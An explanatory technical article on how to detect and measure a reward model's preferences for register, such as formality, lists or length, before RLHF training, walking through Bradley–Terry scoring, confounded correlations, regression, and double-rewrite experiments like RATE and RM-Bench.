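# Finding and challenging a reward model's preferences for register before deployment

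## What a reward model is, and what it means for one to prefer a register

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. A higher reward is supposed to mean that a person would like the response better. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models because training produces more text than human graders could judge. The language model being trained is called the policy, and training adjusts it so that its responses get higher rewards.

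The reward depends on the whole text of a response, so it can depend on the manner of writing as well as the content. Linguists call a manner of writing, such as formal or chatty, a register. If a reward model gives formal replies higher numbers than chatty ones with the same information, the policy may drift toward formality, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers commonly write that a reward model "prefers" one text to another, meaning only that it gives the first a higher number.

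### From people's choices to a score

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it back to economics, philosophy and optimal control. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early example from 2020, in which the company trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare two summaries of the same post and pick the better one. A reward model then learned to predict their picks. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the policy wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and the training procedure made high-scoring summaries more likely.

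Developers ask raters to choose between two answers rather than grade each one because choosing is easier. Few raters could tell a 7.3 from an 8.1 (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), but raters can often tell which of two answers is more accurate. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the language model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

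To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from the 1950s:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r is the reward, and sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose y₁ scores 1.3 and y₂ scores 0.9. The gap is 0.4, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, and 1/1.67 is about 0.60, so the predicted chance that a person picks y₁ is 60%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

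Training adjusts the network so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the response the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.51 if the rater chose y₁ and 0.91 if the rater chose y₂.

That penalty doesn't depend on the rater's reasons, which is how a reward model can learn a preference for register. Suppose raters compare many pairs with identical content, one version formal and one casual, and pick the formal version 60% of the time. The penalty is smallest when the predicted probability is also 60%, which means a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of the formal version. By the standard of its training, a reward model with this gap has no defect, because it has fitted the raters' taste.

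Real pairs differ in several ways at once. In Zhao's example, a rater chooses between two answers to a medical question, one cautious and one shorter but missing a critical caveat, and picks the cautious one. The label does not record how much the caveat, the careful tone, and any dislike of the extra length each affected the choice, so the network learns some weighting of them from many such pairs. Raters also make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward a wrong answer for its confidence. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to score confident prose higher.

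### Why scores compare only within one prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only a difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Take any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score:

(r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Scores of 6.3 and 5.9 predict a 60% chance that the first reply is chosen, and so do scores of 1.3 and 0.9. The choices in the training data therefore don't fix the zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 6 for a reply about taxes and a reward of 2 for a reply about bread are not, by themselves, evidence that the tax reply is better.

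Training does not fix the prompt-level part of a reward model's scores, but that part may still carry information in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored responses to 378 prompts with six open reward models, kept the top 30% of the whole pool, and checked how helpful human annotators had rated the kept responses. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average reward of other replies to the same prompt. This subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt. Yet the kept responses were less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so the prompt-level part of the scores had carried some information about helpfulness.

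The safe way to test for register is to compare the scores of two versions of a reply to the same prompt, because the prompt-dependent constant cancels out. It does not cancel out when a tester changes the prompt and compares the raw scores before and after, so those experiments need a different design.

### From a score to a policy

When developers train a policy on the reward, they usually also penalize it for drifting from a reference policy, which is normally the same language model before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started.

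In the idealised case this objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the probabilities for each prompt to sum to one. The prompt constant cancels again in the rescaling, so it doesn't affect the best policy either. A smaller β amplifies the effect of reward differences between responses, which is one way a mild preference can grow in training. If the reference policy produces a formal and a casual reply equally often, and the formal one has a reward 0.4 higher, the formal reply becomes about 1.5 times as likely as the casual one with β at 1, and about 55 times as likely with β at 0.1.

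Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the recorded choices. The method still defines an implicit reward. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, this reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. A tester with access to both sets of probabilities can compute it for any text, but only once the policy exists.

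### What counts as register

Linguists distinguish variation by situation (a judge writes differently in a ruling and in a birthday card) from variation by speaker, which they call dialect. For the purpose of testing reward models a broader sense is more useful: register is the manner of a text as distinct from its message. It takes in formality, warmth, hedging, jargon, layout, verbosity, dialect and recurring pet words. Some possible replies to a person whose bread will not rise:

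| Contrast | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and casual | "The yeast is most likely inactive. It is advisable to test it in warm water." | "Probably dead yeast! Stick some in warm water and see." |
| Hedged and flat | "It may be that the yeast is no longer active." | "The yeast is dead." |
| Prose and list | "Check the yeast, the water temperature and the rising time." | "Check: 1) yeast, 2) water temperature, 3) rising time." |

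Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give a much starker contrast in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They pair a plain sentence saying that exercise helps people keep a healthy blood pressure and body weight with a version in which physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis".

The hedged and flat replies about yeast do not make quite the same claim, and it remains unclear whether experiments that rewrite responses can fully separate register from content. If they can, a register preference is a systematic difference in reward that register causes while the content stays fixed. To measure it, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, take pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute, subtract the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the version with it, and average the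 differences over pairs and prompts.

A reward model's average preference for a register depends on which prompts are included in the average. Wang and colleagues tested whether an open-weight reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, prefers lists. They found no preference on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, but a strong one on 64 synthetic prompts asking for how-to guides to everyday tasks. A claim that a reward model favours some register is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of prompt, and a test on general prompts can miss a preference that users with one particular need would encounter all the time.

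### Three questions that need separate answers

A gap in reward between two registers shows that the reward model responds to register, but not whether people share the preference or whether anybody wants it in the finished product. Discussions of reward model "bias" often treat these as one question, even though the answers can differ.

In OpenAI's work on summaries, for example, contractors tended to pick longer ones, and the policy ended up writing summaries as long as it was allowed. People preferred one OpenAI model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% of the time once OpenAI controlled for length. So the preference for length was in the training signal, and the raters shared it. Whether it was wanted is less clear, because OpenAI observed that the right length for a summary depends on its purpose. OpenAI also said explicitly that training on human feedback is not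 a method for deciding how a model should behave.

People's preferences are nonetheless the most common yardstick. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure how often a reward model scores the version with more of some attribute above the version with less, which they call skew. By their standard, if people choose the list over the prose in seven cases out of ten, a good reward model should do so at about the same rate, not half the time. This is reasonable for a reward model whose whole job is to imitate people, but the verdict then depends on whose preferences are used. For tasks where people disagree about good behaviour, OpenAI suggested hiring labelers from the groups that the technology will affect.

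Wang and colleagues instead count an attribute as a bias if it raises the reward on average but an LLM judge picks the version with the attribute less than half the time. The judge is a general language model asked which response is better, and it stands in for both people and good taste. Using a judge makes it practical to test many candidate attributes, but the test misses any preference that the judge shares with the reward model, even one that users dislike.

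Sometimes a developer should want a reward model to have a preference that raters lack. For example, raters may find hedged medical answers tiresome, but the maker of a medical assistant may still want hedging where the evidence is weak. A reward model that prefers hedging in those cases would look miscalibrated when compared with people, and only a written statement of what the developer wants can show that the mismatch is deliberate.

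### Testing before there is a policy to release

A reward model can be tested on its own. A tester needs only a prompt, two versions of a reply, and the two scores. Wang and colleagues argue for testing it before anyone optimises a policy on the reward, when a fault is easier to fix, and their method needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Scoring a few thousand pairs of replies also takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for reinforcement learning, which even in 2020 took about 320 GPU-days (the work of 320 graphics processors for a day) on OpenAI's model with 6.7 billion parameters.

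Testing the reward model separately also makes the cause of a habit easier to find. If a finished chatbot writes too many lists, the habit may come from its original training text, from the worked examples it trained on later, or from the reward. A test on the reward model can show whether the reward favors lists, but not how much of that preference the policy will learn.

Reward can now come from an LLM judge instead of a network with a single numerical output. The judge often uses a rubric, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions, where no program can check the answer. Their best variant beat training on a judge's direct ratings by up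 to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and had the policy itself judge responses using rubrics.

Register can still affect scores when the criteria are written down. The instructions for generating rubrics in *MatrixReward* (2026) list style as a dimension that a rubric may cover, alongside correctness and safety, but also warn against rewarding verbosity by itself. Even when a rubric doesn't mention style, a judge has to decide whether an answer is "clear" or "complete", and a tidy list may look more complete than a paragraph that makes the same points. Using several judges may not fix this. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a system that trains on the scores of several judges and makes use of their disagreement, but averaging scores can dilute a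 preference only if some of the judges don't share it.

The same tests apply to all of these. A tester keeps the prompt and rubric fixed, changes the register of the reply, and checks whether the score changes. If the judge only picks a winner, the tester counts how often each register wins. DeepSeek's judge keeps learning along with the policy, however, so a test before training measures a judge that will have changed by the end.

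Researchers have studied register preferences by measuring correlations in preference data and in scored responses, rewriting responses in experiments, comparing reward models with human judges, changing the user's prompt or dialect, running automated searches, inspecting reward models' internals, and examining training runs and deployed systems. Most of this evidence concerns English text and open-weight reward models, whose parameters anyone can download. It applies only indirectly to the private reward models that companies use for their own chatbots.

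## Correlations in preference data and in scored responses

The cheapest test for a register preference uses responses that already exist. A tester labels each response for an attribute such as formality, scores all of them with the reward model, and compares the average reward with and without the attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive method. As a formula:

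naive estimate = (1/n₁) · Σ(W=1) r(x, y) − (1/n₀) · Σ(W=0) r(x, y)

W is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of responses in the two groups.

With enough data, the estimate converges to the difference in average reward between the two groups as they naturally occur. The tester wants the average treatment effect, which is the mean change in reward when the attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. The two quantities are equal if the groups match in everything else that affects the reward, but groups drawn from ordinary writing rarely do.

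### How a confounder creates a preference

Suppose a reward model ignores formality completely. It gives 5 to any clean answer and 3 to any answer with typos. A tester collects 100 formal and 100 casual answers, and the casual ones contain more typos:

| Register | Clean answers | Answers with typos | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 90 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Casual | 60 | 40 | 4.2 |

The naive estimate is 0.6 in favour of formal answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap would mean a 65% chance of choosing the formal reply over the casual one. The true effect of formality is zero, but the estimate would still be 0.6 with 100,000 answers of each kind.

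Typos are a confounder here because they are more common in casual answers and lower the reward regardless of register. A confounder can also hide a preference. If this reward model gave every casual answer a bonus of 0.6, both means would be 4.8 and the tester would report no preference.

A tester who thinks of typos can compare only answers without typos, and the false effect disappears. But casual answers may also differ from formal ones in length, layout, topic and author, and the tester has to think of each difference and label it. The prompt can also be a confounder, because casual answers may mostly be replies to casual questions, and part of a reward model's score depends on the prompt alone.

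Reber and colleagues produced this kind of error on purpose. They took film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and scored them with an open-weight reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. The first letter of a review should not affect its score, but the naive estimate of an opening vowel's effect fell further below zero as they misspelled more words. For one misspelled review, fixing the typos and removing the opening vowel raised the reward from −7.6 to −5.6, and the reward stayed at −5.6 when they put the vowel back.

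### Regression on labelled features

Regression is the standard way to handle many confounders at once. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used it to estimate what they call feature imprints. They had GPT-4 Turbo label both texts in each of 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices released by the AI company Anthropic. The labels covered 19 features: helpfulness, harmlessness, and 17 others that the data weren't meant to teach, including eloquence and positive sentiment. Then they fitted this equation to the rewards:

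reward = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is an imprint, the difference in reward that goes with a feature when the other features in the equation are equal. α has a separate value for each prompt, so it accounts for the part of the score that depends only on the prompt.

Revel and colleagues ran the regression on two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on three datasets, and one was also trained on a fourth, HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the model trained with it. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 and 0.81, respectively. Both models' rewards span about 14 points, so a difference in scale doesn't explain the changes. The reward for eloquence seems to have come from the other datasets or the underlying language model, and training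 on HH-RLHF seems to have weakened it.

The comparison between the two reward models is more convincing than either number alone, because both regressions used the same texts and labels. Each imprint still depends on which features the regression includes. If eloquent answers are also more accurate and accuracy isn't included, the regression attributes the effect of accuracy to eloquence. The labels are also a weak point. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed depending on which language model assigned them, and they warn of circularity when one language model sets the standard for judging another. A labeller that tends to call good answers eloquent would inflate the imprint of eloquence.

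The same study includes a small rewriting test. The language model Mistral 7B changed the tone of a random 1% of the dataset while trying to preserve the meaning, and the analysis kept texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of the original pairs and 71% of the rewritten ones. Revel and colleagues then looked at which label changes went with a switch from agreement to disagreement, and only changes in sentiment were statistically significant. The odds of a switch were 1.13 times as high when the chosen text became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected text became more positive. (The paper's wording has "chosen" in both cases, but its notation for the 1.12 refers to the rejected text.)

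Both results are consistent with a reward model that scores cheerful text higher, but the effect is small. If 10% of pairs would have switched anyway, multiplying the odds by 1.13 raises that to about 11%. The analysis is still partly correlational, because it groups the rewritten texts by which labels happened to change.

### Preferences in the training data

Testers can also look for register preferences in the recorded human choices before anyone trains a reward model on them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* without choosing the features in advance. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and subtract one embedding from the other within each pair. They then train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 components, using about four for any one pair.

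To identify what a component represents, GPT-5 receives five pairs in which it is strong and writes a short description of the difference, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then labels 300 other pairs using that description, which is kept only if the labels correlate with the component. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that humans choose a response, controlling for the difference in length.

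Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Many of the features they found are matters of register:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on chatbot answers) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
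| PRISM (ratings of 21 language models) | Neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | −14% |
| Community Alignment (choices among four answers) | Paragraphs in place of bullet points | −48% |

Some preferences reverse between datasets. Movva and colleagues measured the same features across datasets and found that an informal, expressive tone helped a response on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature they compared. Developers often mix such datasets, so it is hard to predict what a reward model trained on the mixture will favour. Annotators also disagree within a dataset. Those in Community Alignment clearly favour bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

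These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say the features may not have caused people's choices. This matters less for predicting a reward model's behaviour, because training fits the model to the choices whatever the raters' reasons were. If people on LMArena choose answers with headings because those answers are more thorough, a reward model may still learn to reward the headings.

Learned associations may also spread to prompts where they do harm. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability is associated with a 34% lower win rate. Three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who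 asked about it. If hedging is mostly useless in the training examples, the model could also learn to penalise it in medical answers, where it is necessary.

Finding a pattern in the data doesn't show that a particular reward model has learned it. Movva and colleagues tested one such pattern, the tendency of LMArena voters to reject refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers. They reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the pairs that showed this most strongly, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, was 8.9% with the original labels and 46.2% with 1,000 reversals. Random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark barely changed. A developer could use the same method to check whether a reward model's preference for lists or formality comes from its training data.

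The list of features is incomplete. On average, the features capture 67% of the improvement over guessing that an ordinary reward model achieves on the same choices, so other register preferences could account for some of the remaining third. The list may also depend on the set-up. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, rebuilt the method with other embeddings and had trouble reproducing the published features. Many of their components had nearly identical descriptions. The features on such a list are worth testing, but a preference's absence from it is only weak evidence that the preference doesn't exist.

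### What reward models use on unfamiliar text

Verhoeven and colleagues asked which features a reward model relies on when it judges pairs it has never seen. They trained the same reward model, with about a billion parameters, 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five, so they could compare the average probability the model gave to the human choice with and without training on that pair. A large difference means the model had to memorise the pair, whereas a high probability in both cases means that something it learned from other pairs was enough to predict the choice.

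They next trained a small neural network to predict these probabilities from 84 features of each response, along with information about the users and the conversations. To divide each prediction among the features they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. In PRISM, the average contributions were:

| Group of features | Pairs seen in training | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
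| Which language model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Compliance, refusals, disclaimers and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Length and complexity count for more than twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to the reward models learning a rule that favours longer, more complex answers and memorising the cases where people had chosen the shorter one. This is a problem for training a policy, because the policy keeps producing responses that the reward model hasn't seen, and the rule applies to those without the memorised exceptions.

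The low figure for politeness may partly reflect the data rather than a weak preference. A feature's average contribution is small whenever the feature rarely differs within a pair, even if the reward model responds strongly when it does. The figure in the top row can also include effects of register. If one chatbot is consistently more formal than another, the analysis may attribute the effect of formality to the chatbot's identity.

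The effect of model identity is also hard to interpret because the reward models ranked the 21 chatbots much as the users did, so some of the effect could reflect better answers. The reward model is not given the chatbot's name, so the effect must come from differences in the text, which Verhoeven and colleagues attribute to style. They describe their results as associations, not causal estimates. They reached the same conclusions in a reduced version of the study with a reward model three times the size, but did not test still larger ones.

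### The style of particular language models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested more directly whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Their test works even when nobody knows who wrote a text, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. For a language model m, they compute

s(m) = log P(y given x, under m) / number of bytes in y

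This measures how expected the response is under m. They divide by bytes because language models split text into tokens of different sizes. A bland sentence is expected under every language model, so they subtract what m has in common with its peers:

Δs(m) = s(m) − median of s over the other nine language models

A high Δs means that the response is more natural for m than for the rest of the panel. For example, if a response scores −0.5 per byte under one Qwen model and has a median score of −0.6 under the other nine models in the panel, its Δs for that Qwen model is 0.1, and it sounds slightly like Qwen.

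The panel had ten open-weight language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Fein and colleagues took 2,400 real user prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and scored all 4,800 responses with five reward models. For each reward model and each language model they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking by reward with the ranking by Δs.

Most of the correlations were weak. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. But every reward model had at least one absolute correlation of 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. All five tended to give higher rewards to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Resemblance to the older Llama-2-7B correlated with reward at −0.21 for one Skywork reward model and 0.16 for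 an OpenAssistant one.

The correlations are compatible with Fein and colleagues' conclusion that model-specific style contaminates the rewards, but they don't establish it. Text that a capable language model is likely to produce may simply be better text. Resemblance to the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B had a slightly negative correlation with reward in all five cases, which fits this explanation. The opposite signs for Llama-2 don't rule it out, because the OpenAssistant reward model is far less accurate than the others, scoring 26% on RewardBench 2 against their 70% to 89%. Fein and colleagues checked that the correlations survive other ways of computing Δs and other choices of panel, but those checks don't control for the quality of the responses.

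The style correlations also pool responses to 2,400 different prompts, which could inflate them. Elsewhere in the paper, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and length on prompts with 64 candidate responses each. Its average size was 0.32 across all prompts together but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. Since each prompt in the style data comes with two responses, a stricter test could correlate the difference in reward within each pair with the difference in Δs.

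The test also can't cover every style that matters. It needs the probabilities that a language model assigns to a given text, and Fein and colleagues couldn't get these for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whose responses are common in preference data.

### When a correlation is good enough

Naive estimates can be badly wrong on real reward models too. Reber and colleagues compared them with estimates from a method that rewrites each response twice to cancel the rewriter's unintended edits. The naive estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Because the error goes in both directions, a tester can't correct it by lowering every estimate by a standard amount.

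The error could also mislead a developer who is checking whether a fix worked. With one of the reward models in the comparison, NCSOFT tried to remove several biases of FsfairX, including its preference for length. The attempt looks more successful under the naive estimate than under the rewriting method. The rewriting method also suggests that the new reward model may penalise complexity.

Correlations are still a sensible place to start, because a tester can label existing responses once and screen many attributes together, while rewriting thousands of responses for each attribute would take much more work. The screening should compare responses to the same prompt and control for length. Attributes are worth testing in an experiment if their effects are large or reverse between datasets. An attribute that matters for the product, such as hedging in a medical assistant, is worth testing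 even if its correlation is close to zero, since a confounder may be cancelling out a real preference.

Once an experiment has confirmed a preference, correlations can help the developer find the training pairs that may have produced it. The developer can relabel or remove those pairs, retrain the reward model, and see whether the preference weakens. To decide whether a preference is large enough to delay a release, the developer needs to measure its size with the content held fixed, which correlations in existing text can't provide.

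## Experiments that rewrite the response and hold the content fixed

To measure how much a reward model favours formality, a tester can take a casual reply, have a language model (the rewriter) make it formal, and score both versions. If the rewriter changed only the register, the difference in reward would be the effect of register on that reply. But rewriters nearly always change something else too, and most of the work in these experiments goes into keeping those changes from affecting the result.

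### What the experiment should measure

Let X be a prompt, Y(1) a response with the attribute, and Y(0) the same response without it. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))]

where E means the average over prompts and responses. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so the tester has to create the other. Reber and colleagues also define the average for each group of responses separately:

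ATT = E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0)) given W = 1]

ATU = E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0)) given W = 0]

The ATT is the average effect over responses that already have the attribute (W = 1), and the ATU is the average over those that lack it. Suppose 20% of a dataset is formal legal answers and 80% is casual cooking answers. Making the legal answers casual would lower their reward by 0.6, and making the cooking answers formal would raise theirs by 0.1. The ATT is then 0.6, the ATU is 0.1, and the ATE is their weighted average, 0.2. If the policy mostly writes casually before training, the ATU is the most useful of the three, because it estimates how much reward the policy would gain by switching to a formal register.

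Reber and colleagues define the two versions of a response as identical in everything except the attribute being tested. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual more loosely, as a text in which one attribute has changed along with whatever that attribute causes. If formal phrasing takes more words, the extra length is an error under the first definition and part of the effect under the second. Both effects are worth measuring, but they can differ, so a tester should specify which one a result refers to. Real pairs don't fully meet either definition. *Causal Rubrics* calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable to produce and treats rewrites by language models as approximations.

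### Why one rewrite is not enough

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter and found that it nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction, and also tidies layout. When a response was itself a question, GPT-4o sometimes answered it instead of rewriting it. To check for such side effects, they changed the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF and then changed it back. The rewards did not return to their original distribution, as they would have if only sentiment had changed.

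The misspelled film review from the vowel experiment shows how using a single rewrite can mislead. The original, which opens with a vowel, scored −7.6. Both rewrites, one without the opening vowel and one with it restored, scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite puts the effect of an opening vowel at −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but this large penalty is for the typos, which the rewrite corrected. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

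That comparison is the core of their method, RATE:

1. Label each response as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Have the rewriter switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have the rewriter switch it back, starting from the rewritten text.
4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the reward of the one without the attribute from the reward of the one with it. The score of the original plays no part.
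5. Average these differences within each group for the ATT and the ATU, and over all responses for the ATE.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

To see why the errors cancel, divide everything in a response into the attribute W, the features Z that the rewriter never touches (such as the topic), and the features ξ that it may change by accident (such as spelling). Suppose the reward is a sum, a(W, Z) + b(ξ). After two rewrites the difference is

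a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ″) − b(ξ′)

where ξ′ and ξ″ are the accidental features of the two rewrites being compared. If both come from the same distribution, b(ξ″) and b(ξ′) have the same average, and only the effect of the attribute remains. A single rewrite compares the rewriter's habits with the original author's, and those have no reason to match.

Rewriting each response only once can still give the right average treatment effect (ATE) by chance. Because the rewriter also tidies the text, the estimate is too high for responses that lack the attribute and too low for those that have it. These errors cancel if the two groups are the same size and equally untidy. In the vowel experiment, only one group had typos, so the errors didn't cancel.

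### Two assumptions, and how register can break them

RATE assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Rewrites that change formality could easily violate this assumption. If a rewriter always lengthens a text to make it formal and shortens it to make it casual, the formal version is longer in every pair, and RATE's estimate of the effect of formality includes the effect of length. A second rewrite doesn't help, because the rewriter makes the same directional error again.

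The other assumption is that accidental changes add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present. Imagine a reward model that forgives typos in chatty replies but not in formal ones:

| | No typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Casual | 5.0 | 4.5 |

RATE compares two versions without typos and finds that formality has no effect, although formality lowers the reward by 1.5 when a reply has typos. Missing this effect may not matter for a policy that never makes typos, but the same problem can arise with layout or length.

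Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if both assumptions hold and the rewards are bounded. They stress that these conditions are merely sufficient, and that the proof establishes only that imperfect rewrites can work in some situations.

The second rewrite can also fail to restore the attribute. In one sample, the original text explains that British Columbia had promised to stop changing its clocks but had not yet done so. The first rewrite made the text less helpful. The second was meant to make it helpful again, but it opens by thanking the reader for "sharing your thoughts on this matter". The reward was 0.156 for the original, 0.112 for the first rewrite and 0.087 for the second. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore +0.044 with a single rewrite and −0.025 with a double rewrite, and here the single-rewrite estimate is surely closer to the truth. A tester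 should read a sample of the final rewrites before trusting the average.

### Tests with a known answer, and the case of length

In the vowel experiment, the single-rewrite and naive estimates both moved away from zero as the number of typos increased, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

Another test replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose scores should barely depend on length. Film reviews were selected so that the share of long reviews among the positive ones rose from 50% to 100%. As that share rose, the naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but became steadily more negative, and the RATE estimate stayed flat. In a test of helpfulness with the open-weight reward model ArmoRM, where the true effect is unknown but shouldn't depend on how the sample is drawn, the RATE estimate was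 again the most stable of the three.

These experiments support the claim that rewriting twice removes the effects of typos and of skewed samples. They provide little evidence about hedging or warmth, because they tested the first letter of a review, which is about as easy to separate from the message as an attribute can be.

Because RATE's estimates for length on real reward models were so much smaller than the naive ones, Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of their samples shows how this can happen. A forum answer of about 70 words explains why people shake their limbs after stretching. The rewriter expanded it to nearly 120 words and then cut it to under 60:

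| Version | ArmoRM's reward |
|---|---|
| Original, about 70 words | 0.113 |
| Longer rewrite | 0.127 |
| Shortened again | 0.138 |

The longer rewrite scores 0.013 higher than the original but 0.011 lower than a short version from the same rewriter. The original was a little clumsy, so the first comparison measures the effect of better prose as well as length.

The rewriter was instructed to change only length, and in this sample it mostly added padding. RATE therefore suggests only that padding does little to raise scores from these reward models, which were open-weight models from 2024. Longer answers may still score higher when the extra words add information, and a policy in training can add information, or text that looks informative.

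### Fixed test sets that cross content with style

Instead of producing new rewrites for every reward model, a tester can use a fixed set. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built one from about 1,300 prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a good answer and a bad one, the bad one usually containing a subtle error. Both come in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. The reward model has to score the good answer higher in all nine combinations, which fall into three levels of difficulty:

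| | Bad answer, short | Bad answer, detailed | Bad answer, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Good answer, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Good answer, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Their opening example is a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its reward to 4.66.

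In 2024 the reward model with the best average got 46.6% on the Hard comparisons, worse than a coin toss. Scores have risen a great deal since. The later figures below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of open-weight reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best average in 2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
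| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
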